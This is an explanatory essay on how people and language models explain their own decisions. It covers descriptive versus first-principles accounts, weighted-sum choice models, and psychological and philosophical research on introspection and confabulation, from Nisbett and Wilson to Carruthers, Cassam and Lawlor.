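# Explaining One's Own Decisions: Description, First Principles and the Reliability of Self-Reported Values

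## Two ways to explain how one decides

A self-explanation is a person's or AI system's account of how it makes decisions. Judges write opinions, doctors tell patients why they prefer one treatment, and users ask language models (AI systems that generate text) why they recommended one option over another. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about how much such accounts reveal. AI researchers now face the same disagreement, because a language model's explanation can be fluent whether or not it is correct. According to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), these explanations are often plausible but may be unrelated to the computation behind the decision.

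Part of the difficulty is that "How do you decide?" can be answered in two ways. A descriptive account tries to reconstruct the pattern or process that the speaker's decisions already follow. A first-principles account derives what the speaker does or should do from stated principles. A renter who says "looking back, I nearly always took the cheaper flat" is giving a descriptive account. If she says "nobody should spend more than a third of their income on housing, so I go for the cheaper flat", she is reasoning from a principle, and she could have said this before she had ever rented anything.

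If the renter took the more expensive flat half the time, her description is false, but she may still sincerely hold her principle and fail to live up to it. A listener who mistakes her principle for a description will expect choices she does not make. Someone who makes the opposite mistake will credit her with a conviction when she has only reported a habit.

The wording of an answer often does not show which kind it is. "I care more about price than comfort" could be either, and so could a general moral principle. Moral philosophers often use reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* treats these principles as candidate representations of the outlook that a person's judgments express. In the narrow version, the person looks for principles that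 match her initial judgments and smooths out only minor irregularities, so the result is close to a description of her. In the wide version, she also weighs rival principles and the arguments for them, and she may give up judgments she firmly held at first. The principles she ends with may then fit her later judgments much better than her earlier ones.

### Causes, predictions and justifications

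A listener may want a self-explanation to identify what caused a choice, justify that choice, or predict the next one.

Philosophers of action distinguish what causes an action from what justifies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which the agent takes to count in its favour and acts on. It adds explanatory reasons, which explain why the action happened but need not justify or motivate it. In Shakespeare's play, Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, his belief in it explains the killing, and nothing justifies the killing.

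The encyclopedia's other example is closer to everyday self-explanation. A government taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, but some ministers also own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. A minister who cites obesity gives a good reason for the tax, but if the government acted because of the shares, the minister hasn't explained what caused the decision. In that case, knowing about the shares would better help a voter predict what the government will do about salt.

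Prediction is also a separate task, because an agent can predict its own choice without knowing what drives it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) make this point about an earlier experiment by Binder and colleagues, in which language models learned to predict their own responses better than other models could predict them. A model could do this by computing its response internally and then reporting whichever feature of it the experimenter asked about. The prediction would be correct but would contain no information about why the model responds as it does. Similarly, the renter can picture two flats, notice which one attracts her, and correctly predict her choice without knowing what attracted her.

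How one checks a self-explanation therefore depends on what the explanation is for. An experimenter can test a claim about causes by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the choice changes. Observing further choices is enough to test a prediction. Behavioural data cannot establish a justification, which depends on whether the reasons are good.

### Choice as a weighted sum

Most of the experiments that compare what people say they value with what they choose rely on one simple model. Each option has several features, or attributes, and gets a score on each. Each attribute has a weight, a number for how much it counts in the choice. The value of an option is the sum of weight times score:

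V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the option's scores and the w's are the chooser's weights. The chooser picks the option with the higher total. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "classically rational" model.

Suppose the renter scores flats from 0 to 10 on rent, light and commute, where a high rent score means a cheap flat. Flat A scores 9, 3 and 5. Flat B scores 4, 9 and 6. If her weights are 0.6 for rent, 0.1 for light and 0.3 for commute, A is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.2 and B is worth 5.1, so she takes A.

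An observer cannot see the weights and has to infer them from many choices. Each choice rules out some sets of weights. By taking A over B, the renter gains five points of rent and gives up six points of light and one of commute, so five times her rent weight must exceed the sum of six times her light weight and her commute weight. Many sets of weights satisfy that condition, but a hundred choices between flats with different trade-offs leave far fewer.

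Real choosers are not perfectly consistent, so researchers usually fit a probability in place of a strict rule. In the common logistic form, the chance that the renter takes A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(A) − V(B))))

where β measures how closely her choices follow the difference in value. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she takes the better flat almost every time. With β = 1, the gap of 2.1 points between A and B gives her an 89% chance of taking A. Fitting the model means searching for the numbers under which the choices she actually made are most probable.

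The data determine only the product of β and each weight. Fitted coefficients of 1.2, 0.2 and 0.6 could come from weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 with β = 2, or from weights twice as large with β = 1. The econometrician Heiss notes the same property in random utility models, the wider family that includes this one: outcome probabilities depend only on differences in utility and do not change when every utility is multiplied by a constant. Researchers therefore set the scale by convention, which in the renter's case is that the weights sum to 1.

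Morris and colleagues had each participant make 100 choices between options with nine attributes, because their simulations showed that they needed about that many to measure one person's weights accurately. They also tested the fitting procedure on simulated choosers with known weights, and the fitted weights correlated almost perfectly with the true ones. Plunkett and colleagues had language models make 50 choices on behalf of each of 100 invented characters, between options with five attributes, and estimated the weights by logistic regression.

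Suppose a friend asks the renter how much each feature matters to her, and she answers 0.3 for rent, 0.5 for light and 0.2 for commute. The table shows what these weights imply for A, B and a third flat, C, which is very cheap, dark and far from her work.

| Flat | Rent | Light | Commute | Value at fitted weights (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | Value at reported weights (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
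| A | 9 | 3 | 5 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 6 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 1 | 6.4 | 3.7 |

The weights she reported give B a score of 6.9 and A a score of 5.2, but she chooses A. Her answer is therefore wrong as a description of how she chooses, and a letting agent who relied on it would keep showing her bright flats that she turns down. It could still be sound as a view about what she should weigh. Perhaps she works from home and dark rooms make her miserable, in which case she has good reason to pay for light but keeps failing to do it. The questionnaire that Morris and colleagues used asked about description and ideal separately. Participants rated which of two strategies better described how they had chosen, and then which better described how they should choose.

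She might instead offer the principle "I always take the flat with the best rent score." Psychologists call this kind of rule "take the best", or lexicographic choice, because a single attribute determines the choice. The rule gives the right answer for A and B but the wrong one for A and C, where it selects C and the fitted weights favour A by 7.2 to 6.4. An observer who had seen her choose only between flats like A and B could not tell the rule from the weights, and her principle would look like an accurate self-description until a flat like C came on the market.

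Even the correct weights don't fully specify a decision procedure, the process by which an agent actually gets from a situation to a choice. One shortcut that Morris and colleagues tested for is to note which option is better on each attribute, ignoring by how much, and add up the weights of the attributes each option wins. If the renter used her fitted weights this way, her choice would change. She would take C over A by 0.6 to 0.4, because C wins on rent, if only by a point.

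This is a practical problem for anyone who treats fitted weights as the truth when checking a self-report. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants used the full weighted sum, while the rest used shortcuts. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone used the full sum, so they probably misjudged how well people understood their own decisions. The newer models are also limited, because they assume that a person keeps the same weights and method throughout and that attributes do not interact, so that a long commute cannot matter more when the flat is also dark. Fitted weights are good evidence about what someone will choose next among similar options, but weaker evidence about the process that produced the choices. Quite different sets of values can also fit the same record, which further weakens the evidence about process.

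### Holding a principle without deciding by it

A mismatch between someone's principles and the way she decides doesn't necessarily indicate error or bad faith. Moral philosophers distinguish what makes a decision right (the criterion of rightness) from the procedure a person uses to reach it. Askell (2017), in *Act utilitarianism*, gives the example of a gun with a misaligned sight. The criterion of a good shot is that it hits the target, but the shooter is more likely to hit it by aiming two feet to the right.

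The distinction became prominent in debates over consequentialism, the family of moral theories in which the right act is the one with the best outcome. Bergström (1996), in *Reflections on Consequentialism*, traces the distinction back at least to the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Critics had objected that nobody could apply such a theory to real decisions, or that trying to do so led to paradox. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that these objections confuse an account of what makes acts right with a method for making decisions. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a textbook chapter, borrows a comparison from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. A golf ball in the air obeys physical laws, but players can plan a shot without calculating any forces.

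Using the criterion to decide can be a mistake by its own standard. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, points out that in some emergencies the best outcome requires acting too fast to weigh consequences. Other choices, such as which shoelace to tie first, are too trivial to be worth the effort. Working out the best amount of time to spend on a decision also leads to a regress, since one must first work out how long to spend on working that out. Quick calculation can also go wrong. In an example from *Act utilitarianism*, a naive utilitarian promises to watch a stranger's purse and then gives it to the first needy person who comes along, considering the value of the money but overlooking the effect on trust.

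Railton's central case is a devoted husband called Juan. When a friend remarks on how much he does for his wife, Linda, Juan says that he loves her and that it means a lot to him to do things for her. The friend then asks how he squares this with the needs of people who are worse off. Juan answers that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs, and that nobody could have one if everyone were always asking who had the most need. He has given two explanations of the same conduct. His love for Linda moves him from day to day, and the point about a better world is his defence of living that way. Both can be true, but the friend would badly misunderstand Juan by supposing that he works out the general good before doing things for Linda.

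In Railton's account, Juan's principle still helps explain his conduct through a counterfactual condition. Juan does not usually act in order to do what is right, but he would try to lead a different sort of life if he came to think that his own was morally indefensible. A principle can therefore help explain a whole pattern of conduct without being a premise in any single decision. To find out whether someone holds a principle in this way, one would have to see what she does when she becomes convinced that her habits violate it, and a record of ordinary choices may never contain such a case.

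Railton also suggests that the good might consist of several things, such as happiness, knowledge and autonomy, each with its own weight, and that the right act is the one that most increases the weighted sum in the long run. This has the same form as the model of the renter's choices, but Railton proposes it as a standard for acts and does not claim that anyone computes it. A renter's standard can also differ from the way she chooses. A second renter, for example, might sincerely believe that the best flat is the one that scores highest on weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, yet shop by rent alone because it is quick. Offered A and C, she takes C and ends up 0.8 points worse off by her own standard. Her choices would fit a model in which rent has all the weight. If she then reports weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, she has stated her criterion correctly but misdescribed her procedure.

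Some philosophers think this separation makes it too easy to defend a principle. Bergström imagines a man about to go to the cinema who could instead buy lottery ticket 4711, which happens to be the winning one, and give the million dollars to charity. If the right act is whichever has the best outcome, he ought to buy that ticket, even though he cannot know it will win. Bergström concludes that this criterion is unacceptable, because moral norms are supposed to guide action. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, raises the related worry that it can be problematic to tell people to decide by rules and then deny that the rules play any part in making their acts right.

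A defender of the distinction can answer that a criterion may be correct even if nobody can apply it. That answer may succeed in moral theory, but it does not help a listener predict what a speaker will do. A listener who knows Juan's principle can at least expect him to change his life under certain conditions. A principle that would not affect his conduct under any conditions could still justify that conduct, but it would not explain it.

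This leaves open whether Juan or the renter can know their own procedures well enough to report them, and the main views disagree about how anyone could. On the after-the-fact view, people have little access to the processes behind their choices, and their explanations are plausible theories they form afterwards. Inferentialists hold that people learn what they value much as an observer would, by inferring it from evidence about themselves, including their past behaviour. On the commitment view, saying what one values is often a way of making up one's mind, closer to a decision than to a finding. Defenders of direct access hold that people can learn about at least some of their own mental processes by a route nobody else has. Morris and colleagues compare this to hearing a song in one's head, rather than inferring from one's humming that a song must be playing there.

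## The case that self-explanations are theories made up afterwards

Most modern argument about the after-the-fact view starts from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977). They noted that people answer fluently when asked why they took a job or why they like a friend. They proposed that people judge what would plausibly cause a choice of that kind and report it as the cause, rather than looking back at the process that produced the choice.

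Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a great deal about the contents of their own minds. A person knows her own history, what she is attending to and what she feels, and she usually knows her evaluations and plans better than an observer does. But Nisbett and Wilson doubted that she can also observe her mental processes, the operations that lead from a situation to a judgment or choice. When someone asks a man for his mother's maiden name, the name comes to him, but he usually can't say how he found it. One acquaintance of theirs thought he could, because he had first remembered his uncle's surname, which was the same. But the uncle's name was only an intermediate result, and he could not say how he had found that.

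By this standard, the renter may well know that she prefers flat A and that she was thinking about the rent. If she adds that the low rent made her prefer the flat, or that rent counted six times as much as light, she is claiming more than she can observe.

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people get their causal theories mostly from their culture, both as explicit rules ("I stopped because the light was changing") and as vaguer assumptions. They may also draw on what they have seen occur together in their own lives, or look for a cause that resembles the effect. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that none of his enemies had come. He could easily be right. On this view, people explain themselves correctly when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

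### Three experiments

The psychologist Norman Maier ran the oldest of the three in 1931. He hung two cords from a laboratory ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together, but the cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The room contained poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and participants soon found easy solutions, such as lengthening a cord. Maier kept asking for another method. Most people could not find the hard one, which was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging. Participants then typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

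Maier immediately asked the participants how they had thought of the idea. Some said that it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier had also shown some participants another hint beforehand, twirling a weight on a cord, which did not help people solve the problem. All of these participants credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped. Nisbett and Wilson therefore doubted that even the people who named the right cause had observed its effect on their thinking.

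Nisbett and Wilson ran the word-pair study themselves, with 81 male psychology students. The students memorised a list that included eight pairs, each chosen to bring a particular word to mind later. A student who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, should be more likely to say "Tide" when naming a detergent. All eight pairs made their target word more likely, on average doubling the share of students who gave it from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

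When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably influenced their answers. Nisbett and Wilson checked these reports by dividing the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number the pair had influenced. For example, if 8 of 40 students who learned a pair gave the target word, compared with 4 of 40 who did not learn it, the pair accounted for about four answers. If two students reported its influence, the ratio would be 50%. The actual ratios ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words, nobody reported a real influence, and for others, more than twice as many students reported an influence as the pair had probably influenced.

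These figures also limit what the study can show about any one student. If the pairs raised the rate from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave a target word would have given it anyway. A student who explained that he said "Tide" because his mother used it may have been right. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that in several of their studies participants may have been right to think that something else mattered more. They also said they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Their studies show that people can misidentify causes in a wide range of tasks, but not how often they do so in ordinary life.

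In their stocking experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* gives the results from a fuller 1978 report: 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% from left to right. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone said no.

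### Disputes over the stockings

The shoppers may have been telling the truth. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, develop a reply first made by Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*. The shoppers inspected the stockings one at a time from left to right, as people usually do with a row of items. If a shopper prefers each new pair as long as it is no worse than the last, and all the pairs are identical, she will end up with the rightmost one. She is still judging quality, and position matters only because it sets the order in which she inspects the pairs. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the one seen on Thursday. Nobody would say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced that choice.

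If this is what happened, the shopper was in Othello's position. The pairs did not differ in quality, but her belief that they did could still have been her reason. This reply cannot fully explain the result, though, because a shopper who followed the rule strictly would always take the rightmost pair, and only 40% did. Nisbett and Wilson did not ask whether people had compared the pairs in this way, so the experiment cannot settle whether the reply is right.

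Later tests of the position effect have had mixed results. Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006), in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, found a preference for the rightmost item in only one particular spatial arrangement. Nakajima and colleagues describe another experiment, using athletic socks, that reproduced this preference only when passers-by were under time pressure. In their own field studies in Japan, they estimated that cafeteria customers took an average of 129 pairs of chopsticks from the right-hand bin and 66 from the left. Supermarket shoppers facing four rows of the same product also took more from the right. But an earlier supermarket study in California found that 71% of items came from the middle two of four rows, and Rodway, Schepman and Lambert (2012), in *Preferring the One in the Middle*, found a preference for the centre among five identical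 pairs of socks in a vertical line. Position clearly can affect such choices, but the favoured position varies with the setting. These re-tests do not affect the two-cord and word-pair results.

Nakajima and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a blood-pressure cuff on one arm led participants to pick items from shelves with a particular hand. Those who used the right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost row, and those who used the left hand took 63% from the leftmost. If convenience also guided the stocking shoppers, quality was not their reason and the sceptical reading is correct. But the shoppers were naming the best pair, so a finding about picking items from shelves may not apply to them.

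According to *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), the stocking experiment doesn't test introspection of deciding. Sceptics ask people what caused the decision, not what deciding was like, and people answer by reasoning and remembering. On this reading, the shoppers failed at causal inference. If so, the experiment isn't evidence against introspection, but that doesn't help a listener who wants a self-explanation to name causes.

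### The comparison with observers

Nisbett and Wilson base their central argument on a comparison between participants and observers who know only a description of the situation. An observer cannot introspect on a stranger's choice, so if her explanation matches the participant's, including the mistakes, both are probably drawing on the same common theory. In the word-pair study, for instance, observers expected roughly the same pairs to have an influence as participants reported, and both groups were wrong about which pairs did.

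Nisbett and Nancy Bellows made a more detailed comparison. Women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then said how each factor had affected those judgments. Observers saw no file and predicted how such factors would affect their own judgments. Because different readers saw different versions, the experimenters could calculate each factor's actual effect on the average judgment. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

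| Judgment | Readers' reports with observers' predictions | Readers' reports with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, but the observers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson attribute this to the culture's clear rules about what counts as a sign of intelligence. They similarly argue that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can partly report how they weigh evidence because they have studied how to weigh it. They therefore propose that a correct report should count as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

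Participants could agree with observers and still have access to the causes of their own judgments, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. A reader with perfect insight into her judgment of intelligence would also have matched the observers, since the observers were right. The mistakes that participants and observers shared about liking are better evidence that participants lacked access, because a reader with insight would not have made them. But each correlation compares group averages across only five factors. Readers could share a mistaken belief about how much good looks usually matter and still know whether looks mattered more or less than usual to them. Averaging would hide that knowledge, and an experiment in which each reader sees only one file cannot measure it.

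Smith and Miller objected that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests, and when they reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data they found clear evidence that readers did have access to their own processes. They also complained that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their view so that nothing could refute it. The comparison with observers partly answers this complaint, since choosers could turn out to be more accurate than observers, and Newell and Shanks cite later experiments in which they were. But Nisbett and Wilson allowed that a person might be more accurate than an observer because she knows, for example, that she loathes strangers who slap her on the back, and they counted this as knowledge of content rather than process. A determined sceptic could explain away almost any such success in the same way. A listener who only wants to predict the speaker need not settle the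 dispute, because a report that is more accurate than an outsider's guess is useful wherever the extra accuracy comes from.

### Attention and the timing of reports

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, explained the failures differently. People can report information they attended to, because it passed through short-term memory. If an experimenter asks people about something they never attended to, they have no memory of it and must infer an answer.

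Reports should therefore be most reliable when people think aloud during a task, because they only have to put into words what they are already thinking. Reports become less reliable when people must supply reasons they would not normally think about, or when time has passed. A general question after many trials, such as "How did you do these tasks?", makes people piece an answer together from whatever they recall. Detailed reports are also more credible. Someone who says only that she broke a problem into subgoals may be guessing, but if she immediately names subgoals that fit both the problem and her other behaviour, it is hard to explain how she could do so without remembering them.

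Later experiments support part of this. Newell and Shanks criticise a study of simulated hiring decisions in which participants rated the importance of each ability test only after 40 further trials without feedback. When another team asked for ratings after every prediction, people's ratings matched their choices well. Careful questioning may also help. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues found that people who had expert help describing a choice usually noticed when an experimenter had secretly swapped it.

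Newell and Shanks go further and conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they reviewed. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that poor measures of awareness have weakened the case for such influences, but think Newell and Shanks understate the evidence.

The experimenters questioned participants in the two-cord and word-pair experiments straight away, so delay is a weak defence of the participants' answers. A better defence is that participants noticed the cord or the words but not any effect on their thinking. This concedes much of what the sceptics claim, because people can report everything that crossed their minds and still leave out what caused their choices. It still allows that people know what they were thinking. The renter can probably say what was on her mind when she turned down flat B, but how much light matters to her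 in general is the kind of question that Ericsson and Simon trusted people least to answer.

### Moral reasons after moral verdicts

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) claims that moral judgments usually come from intuition, a quick evaluation without conscious steps of reasoning, and not from the arguments people give for them. On his account, people reason afterwards, when someone asks for a justification, and usually to influence others. Haidt compares the speaker to a lawyer building a case, whereas older theories treated the speaker as a judge looking for the truth.

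Haidt's opening example is a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and suffer no harm. Most people immediately say it was wrong, then search for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. Many eventually admit that they have no explanation but still insist that the act was wrong. On his account, someone who condemns the pair "because it could harm a child" has given a first-principles argument, but she may mistake it for a description of how she reached her verdict.

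Haidt makes the same point about abortion. Opponents of abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception, and earlier researchers treated that belief as a source of their opposition. He points out that the correlation could equally arise because a gut feeling against abortion leads people to the belief.

He presents the model as a plausible alternative, not as established fact, partly because much of his evidence comes from outside moral judgment. In the model, reasoning can occasionally produce a verdict, and one person's arguments can change another's intuitions. The model describes how people judge and does not recommend judging that way. The sibling story has a further weakness as evidence, because its author removed the usual grounds for objecting. It shows that a verdict can survive without those grounds, but not how often reasons produce the verdict when they are available.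 Also, people who admit that they cannot explain their verdict have stopped inventing explanations by that point.

### Interpreting oneself

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people know their own attitudes fairly well, but mainly doubted that they know the causes. The philosopher Peter Carruthers extends the doubt to the attitudes themselves. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive...*, Carruthers (2011) argues that people have a single "mindreading" faculty for working out what anyone thinks, and that they use it on themselves too. He argues that this faculty has only sensory evidence. For other people, that means what they say and do. In her own case, a person can also use her inner speech and mental images, but she still has to interpret them. If the sentence "honesty matters most to me" runs through her head, she has to work out what attitude it expresses, much as she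 would if a friend had said it. Carruthers accepts that people's reports of their attitudes are generally reliable, but he denies that special access explains why.

His main example comes from experiments in which students write essays against their own opinion, for example in favour of higher tuition fees. Some believe they have little choice, while others sign a form saying they are writing freely. Only the students who think they chose freely later report weaker opposition to the increase, or even support for it, although both groups argue equally well.

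Carruthers proposes that these students unconsciously judge that they have freely done something bad, and feel uneasy. On the questionnaire, they try out answers and choose the one that feels right, which is the one that makes the essay seem less bad. If the experimenter first asks how important the issue is, they call it unimportant and then report as much opposition as before. He argues that direct access to their opinions should prevent this. A question about fees should bring a student's real opinion to mind, and if she could observe it, she would know she was lying and should feel worse.

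Some philosophers reply that people sometimes have direct access to their own thoughts and sometimes interpret themselves. Carruthers answers that nobody has given a principled account of when each happens. Ericsson and Simon use attention to distinguish the two, but Carruthers points out that people often confabulate about everyday thoughts they should have been paying attention to.

A commentator on Carruthers's essay raised another difficulty. Suppose a student hears herself think that fees should not rise. To conclude that she believes it, she seems to need evidence that her inner speech usually matches her beliefs, but it is hard to see how she could have gathered that evidence without some other way of knowing her beliefs. The commentator allowed that Carruthers may not mean inference in this sense. Carruthers describes a fast, automatic reading of one's own speech, which people almost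 never check because the mindreading faculty treats anyone who thinks she is in a mental state as being in it. This would also explain why self-knowledge feels direct.

Another possible explanation of the essay experiments is that the students really changed their minds. In Bem and McConnell's version, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, participants whose opinions had shifted said they had held the same opinion a week before, although the experimenters' records showed otherwise. They could have known their present opinion and been unaware only that it had changed. Carruthers replies that the shift occurs only when people have a chance to express an opinion, and that there is no plausible way for a question about people's beliefs to give them new ones. His reply depends on people answering such a question by reporting beliefs they already have. If they sometimes make up their minds as they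 answer, the question could easily produce a new belief.

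## Two defences: inferring one's values and deciding on them

Even if people have to interpret themselves, as Carruthers argues, they may do so correctly, and inferentialists rely on this possibility. The philosopher Richard Moran, a leading defender of the commitment view, relies instead on the possibility that people sometimes know their answer to a question because they made up their minds as they gave it. If a friend asks someone what she values, an inferentialist would have her consider evidence about herself, whereas Moran would have her think about the things she might value.

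### Values as something to find out

Quassim Cassam, in *Knowing Yourself*, a draft chapter of his *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014), contrasts trivial self-knowledge, such as knowing that you believe you are wearing socks, with "substantial" self-knowledge, which covers a person's character, values, emotions and abilities. People rarely struggle with the trivial kind, but substantial self-knowledge takes effort and can fail, partly because people have a self-image to protect. The difference is one of degree. Gertler, in *Critical notice of Quassim Cassam, Self-Knowledge for Humans*, points out that Cassam thinks people can be wrong even about trivial matters, as when someone orders chocolate ice cream and then realises that she wanted vanilla.

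In an early diary, the British politician Tony Benn asked himself whether he was a socialist. Cassam reads this as a question about Benn's values. To answer it, Benn would have had to consider what he cared about and how he tended to explain political events, as well as which socialist doctrines he believed. His conduct alone would not have settled the question either. Friedrich Engels drank heavily and lived well, but it would be hard to deny that he was a socialist. Conversely, someone could behave impeccably towards people of every race and still feel solidarity only with her own.

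Cassam's *Self-Knowledge and Inference*, another chapter draft, sets out how people could know such things. A person knows that she has an attitude when she soundly infers it from good enough evidence. That evidence can include her inner speech, dreams, passing thoughts and feelings as well as her actions. The inference may be too quick for her to notice, and it depends on some implicit theory of how minds work, such as the assumption that people tend to linger over thoughts of what they want. The view concerns standing attitudes, which people keep even while asleep, so it applies naturally to values.

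One of Cassam's arguments works by elimination. Knowledge of one's own attitudes must rest on inference, on inner observation or on nothing. Knowledge that rested on nothing would be empty, like knowing that "I am here now", but people can be wrong or ignorant about their own attitudes, so this knowledge is not empty. Cassam rejects inner observation on other grounds and concludes that only inference remains. The argument therefore depends on his case against inner observation, which defenders of direct access dispute.

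He also appeals to a 1959 experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith. Sixty students did long, repetitive tasks. The experimenters then paid some $1, and others $20, to tell a waiting student that the tasks were enjoyable. A control group only did the tasks. Those paid $1 later rated the tasks as significantly more enjoyable than those paid $20, whose ratings were close to the control group's. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that each student in effect asked what attitude would lead someone to say such a thing. On Bem's account, $20 was enough to explain saying it but $1 was not, so the students paid $1 inferred that they must have enjoyed the tasks.

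Cassam acknowledges that Bem's theory is controversial among psychologists. Even if it is correct, the experiment is evidence only that people infer their attitudes, not that they come to know them by doing so. The experimenters assigned the payments at random, so the students who received $1 had presumably enjoyed the tasks no more than anyone else. If they inferred their attitude from what they had said, they probably overestimated how much they had enjoyed the tasks. To argue that inference gives people knowledge of their attitudes, Cassam relies more on examples, and he takes his main one from Lawlor.

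### Katherine's evidence

In *Knowing What One Wants*, Lawlor (2009) imagines a young woman, Katherine, who is watching her son sleep when she hears the words "have another" in her head. She can't tell whether this is the answer to a question she has been considering or only a sign that she ought to consider it. She feels that she either does or doesn't want a second child, and that it is important to find out which.

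Katherine starts paying attention to what goes through her mind. As she puts away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. When an acquaintance announces a pregnancy, she feels something that could be envy. She imagines a baby waking her for feeds and finds that she enjoys returning to the scene. To test the idea, she tells herself "I think I want another" and notices whether she resists it. She may even act on it for a while, for example by keeping the baby clothes.

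From all this, Katherine infers that she wants another child. Lawlor calls the method "causal self-interpretation" because Katherine is asking what causes her to keep having these thoughts, not whether they are reasonable or whether a second child would be a good idea. The inference depends on several other judgments. If she decides that the pang she felt was not envy, or that her daydreams are only nostalgia, she has less reason to think she wants another child.

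Katherine could easily be wrong about wanting a second child. She might notice that every child she imagines is just like her son, and that she also daydreams about keeping him small. In that case, she wants to have him all over again rather than have another child. Lawlor describes two signs that Katherine has found the right answer. The desire should explain why these particular images keep coming back, and accepting it should change them. She may begin to feel hope or anticipation, and to ask how they might manage to have another child instead of whether she wants one.

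Neither sign is conclusive, as Lawlor recognises. Some people find uncertainty so uncomfortable that they cling to the first answer they try and then live by it, so the ease Katherine hopes for could come simply from having an answer. Others never settle on one, because some more complicated desire could always explain the same feelings. Katherine's story is also invented, so it can show how this kind of inference might work but not how often people get it right.

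In support, Gertler cites experimental studies by Schultheiss and Brunstein (1999), which suggest that people can detect motives they are not conscious of by vividly imagining a future situation and noticing how it would make them feel. But those studies concerned people's attitudes to playing a competitive video game. As Gertler notes, most people probably have less emotion invested in that than in whether to have a child.

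### Private evidence and better observers

Cassam adds a best friend, Melissa, who also wonders whether Katherine wants another child. Melissa can use only what Katherine says and does. If she sees that Katherine has kept the baby clothes, she can't tell whether the reason is thrift, sentiment or a half-formed plan. Both women are making inferences, but Katherine can also use the daydreams and the pang as evidence.

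This gives Katherine modest privileged access. She could be more accurate than an observer, as Nisbett and Wilson's test of self-awareness requires, because she has more evidence, even if she can't observe her own mental processes. But she would lose much of this advantage if she told Melissa everything that had gone through her mind, because Melissa could then make the same inference.

Having more evidence doesn't guarantee a better conclusion. According to Gertler, spouses and close friends are typically more accurate than the person herself at predicting actions that come from deep-seated, unconscious motives. People have an emotional stake in how they see themselves, and conscious reflection is a poor guide to such motives. They often understand themselves better if they disregard their feelings and look at their past behaviour, or even at information about their peers. Gertler accepts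 that inner evidence can help people understand their attitudes and emotions, and she limits the observers' advantage to actions that conscious deliberation does not control. Melissa might therefore be worse than Katherine at judging whether Katherine longs for a baby, but better at predicting whether Katherine will be patient with one.

People may also need to interpret the inner evidence. Some philosophers object that if people knew all their attitudes by inference, each inference would need premises about other attitudes, which they would have to infer in turn, without end. Cassam replies that Katherine infers her desire from passing thoughts and feelings, which are not standing attitudes, and that she might know about these directly. But according to Gertler, the published book treats knowledge of most such feelings as inferential too. To recognise a pang as envy, Katherine has to consider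 what prompted it and what has been on her mind lately. She could therefore misidentify the feeling or misjudge what it shows about her desires.

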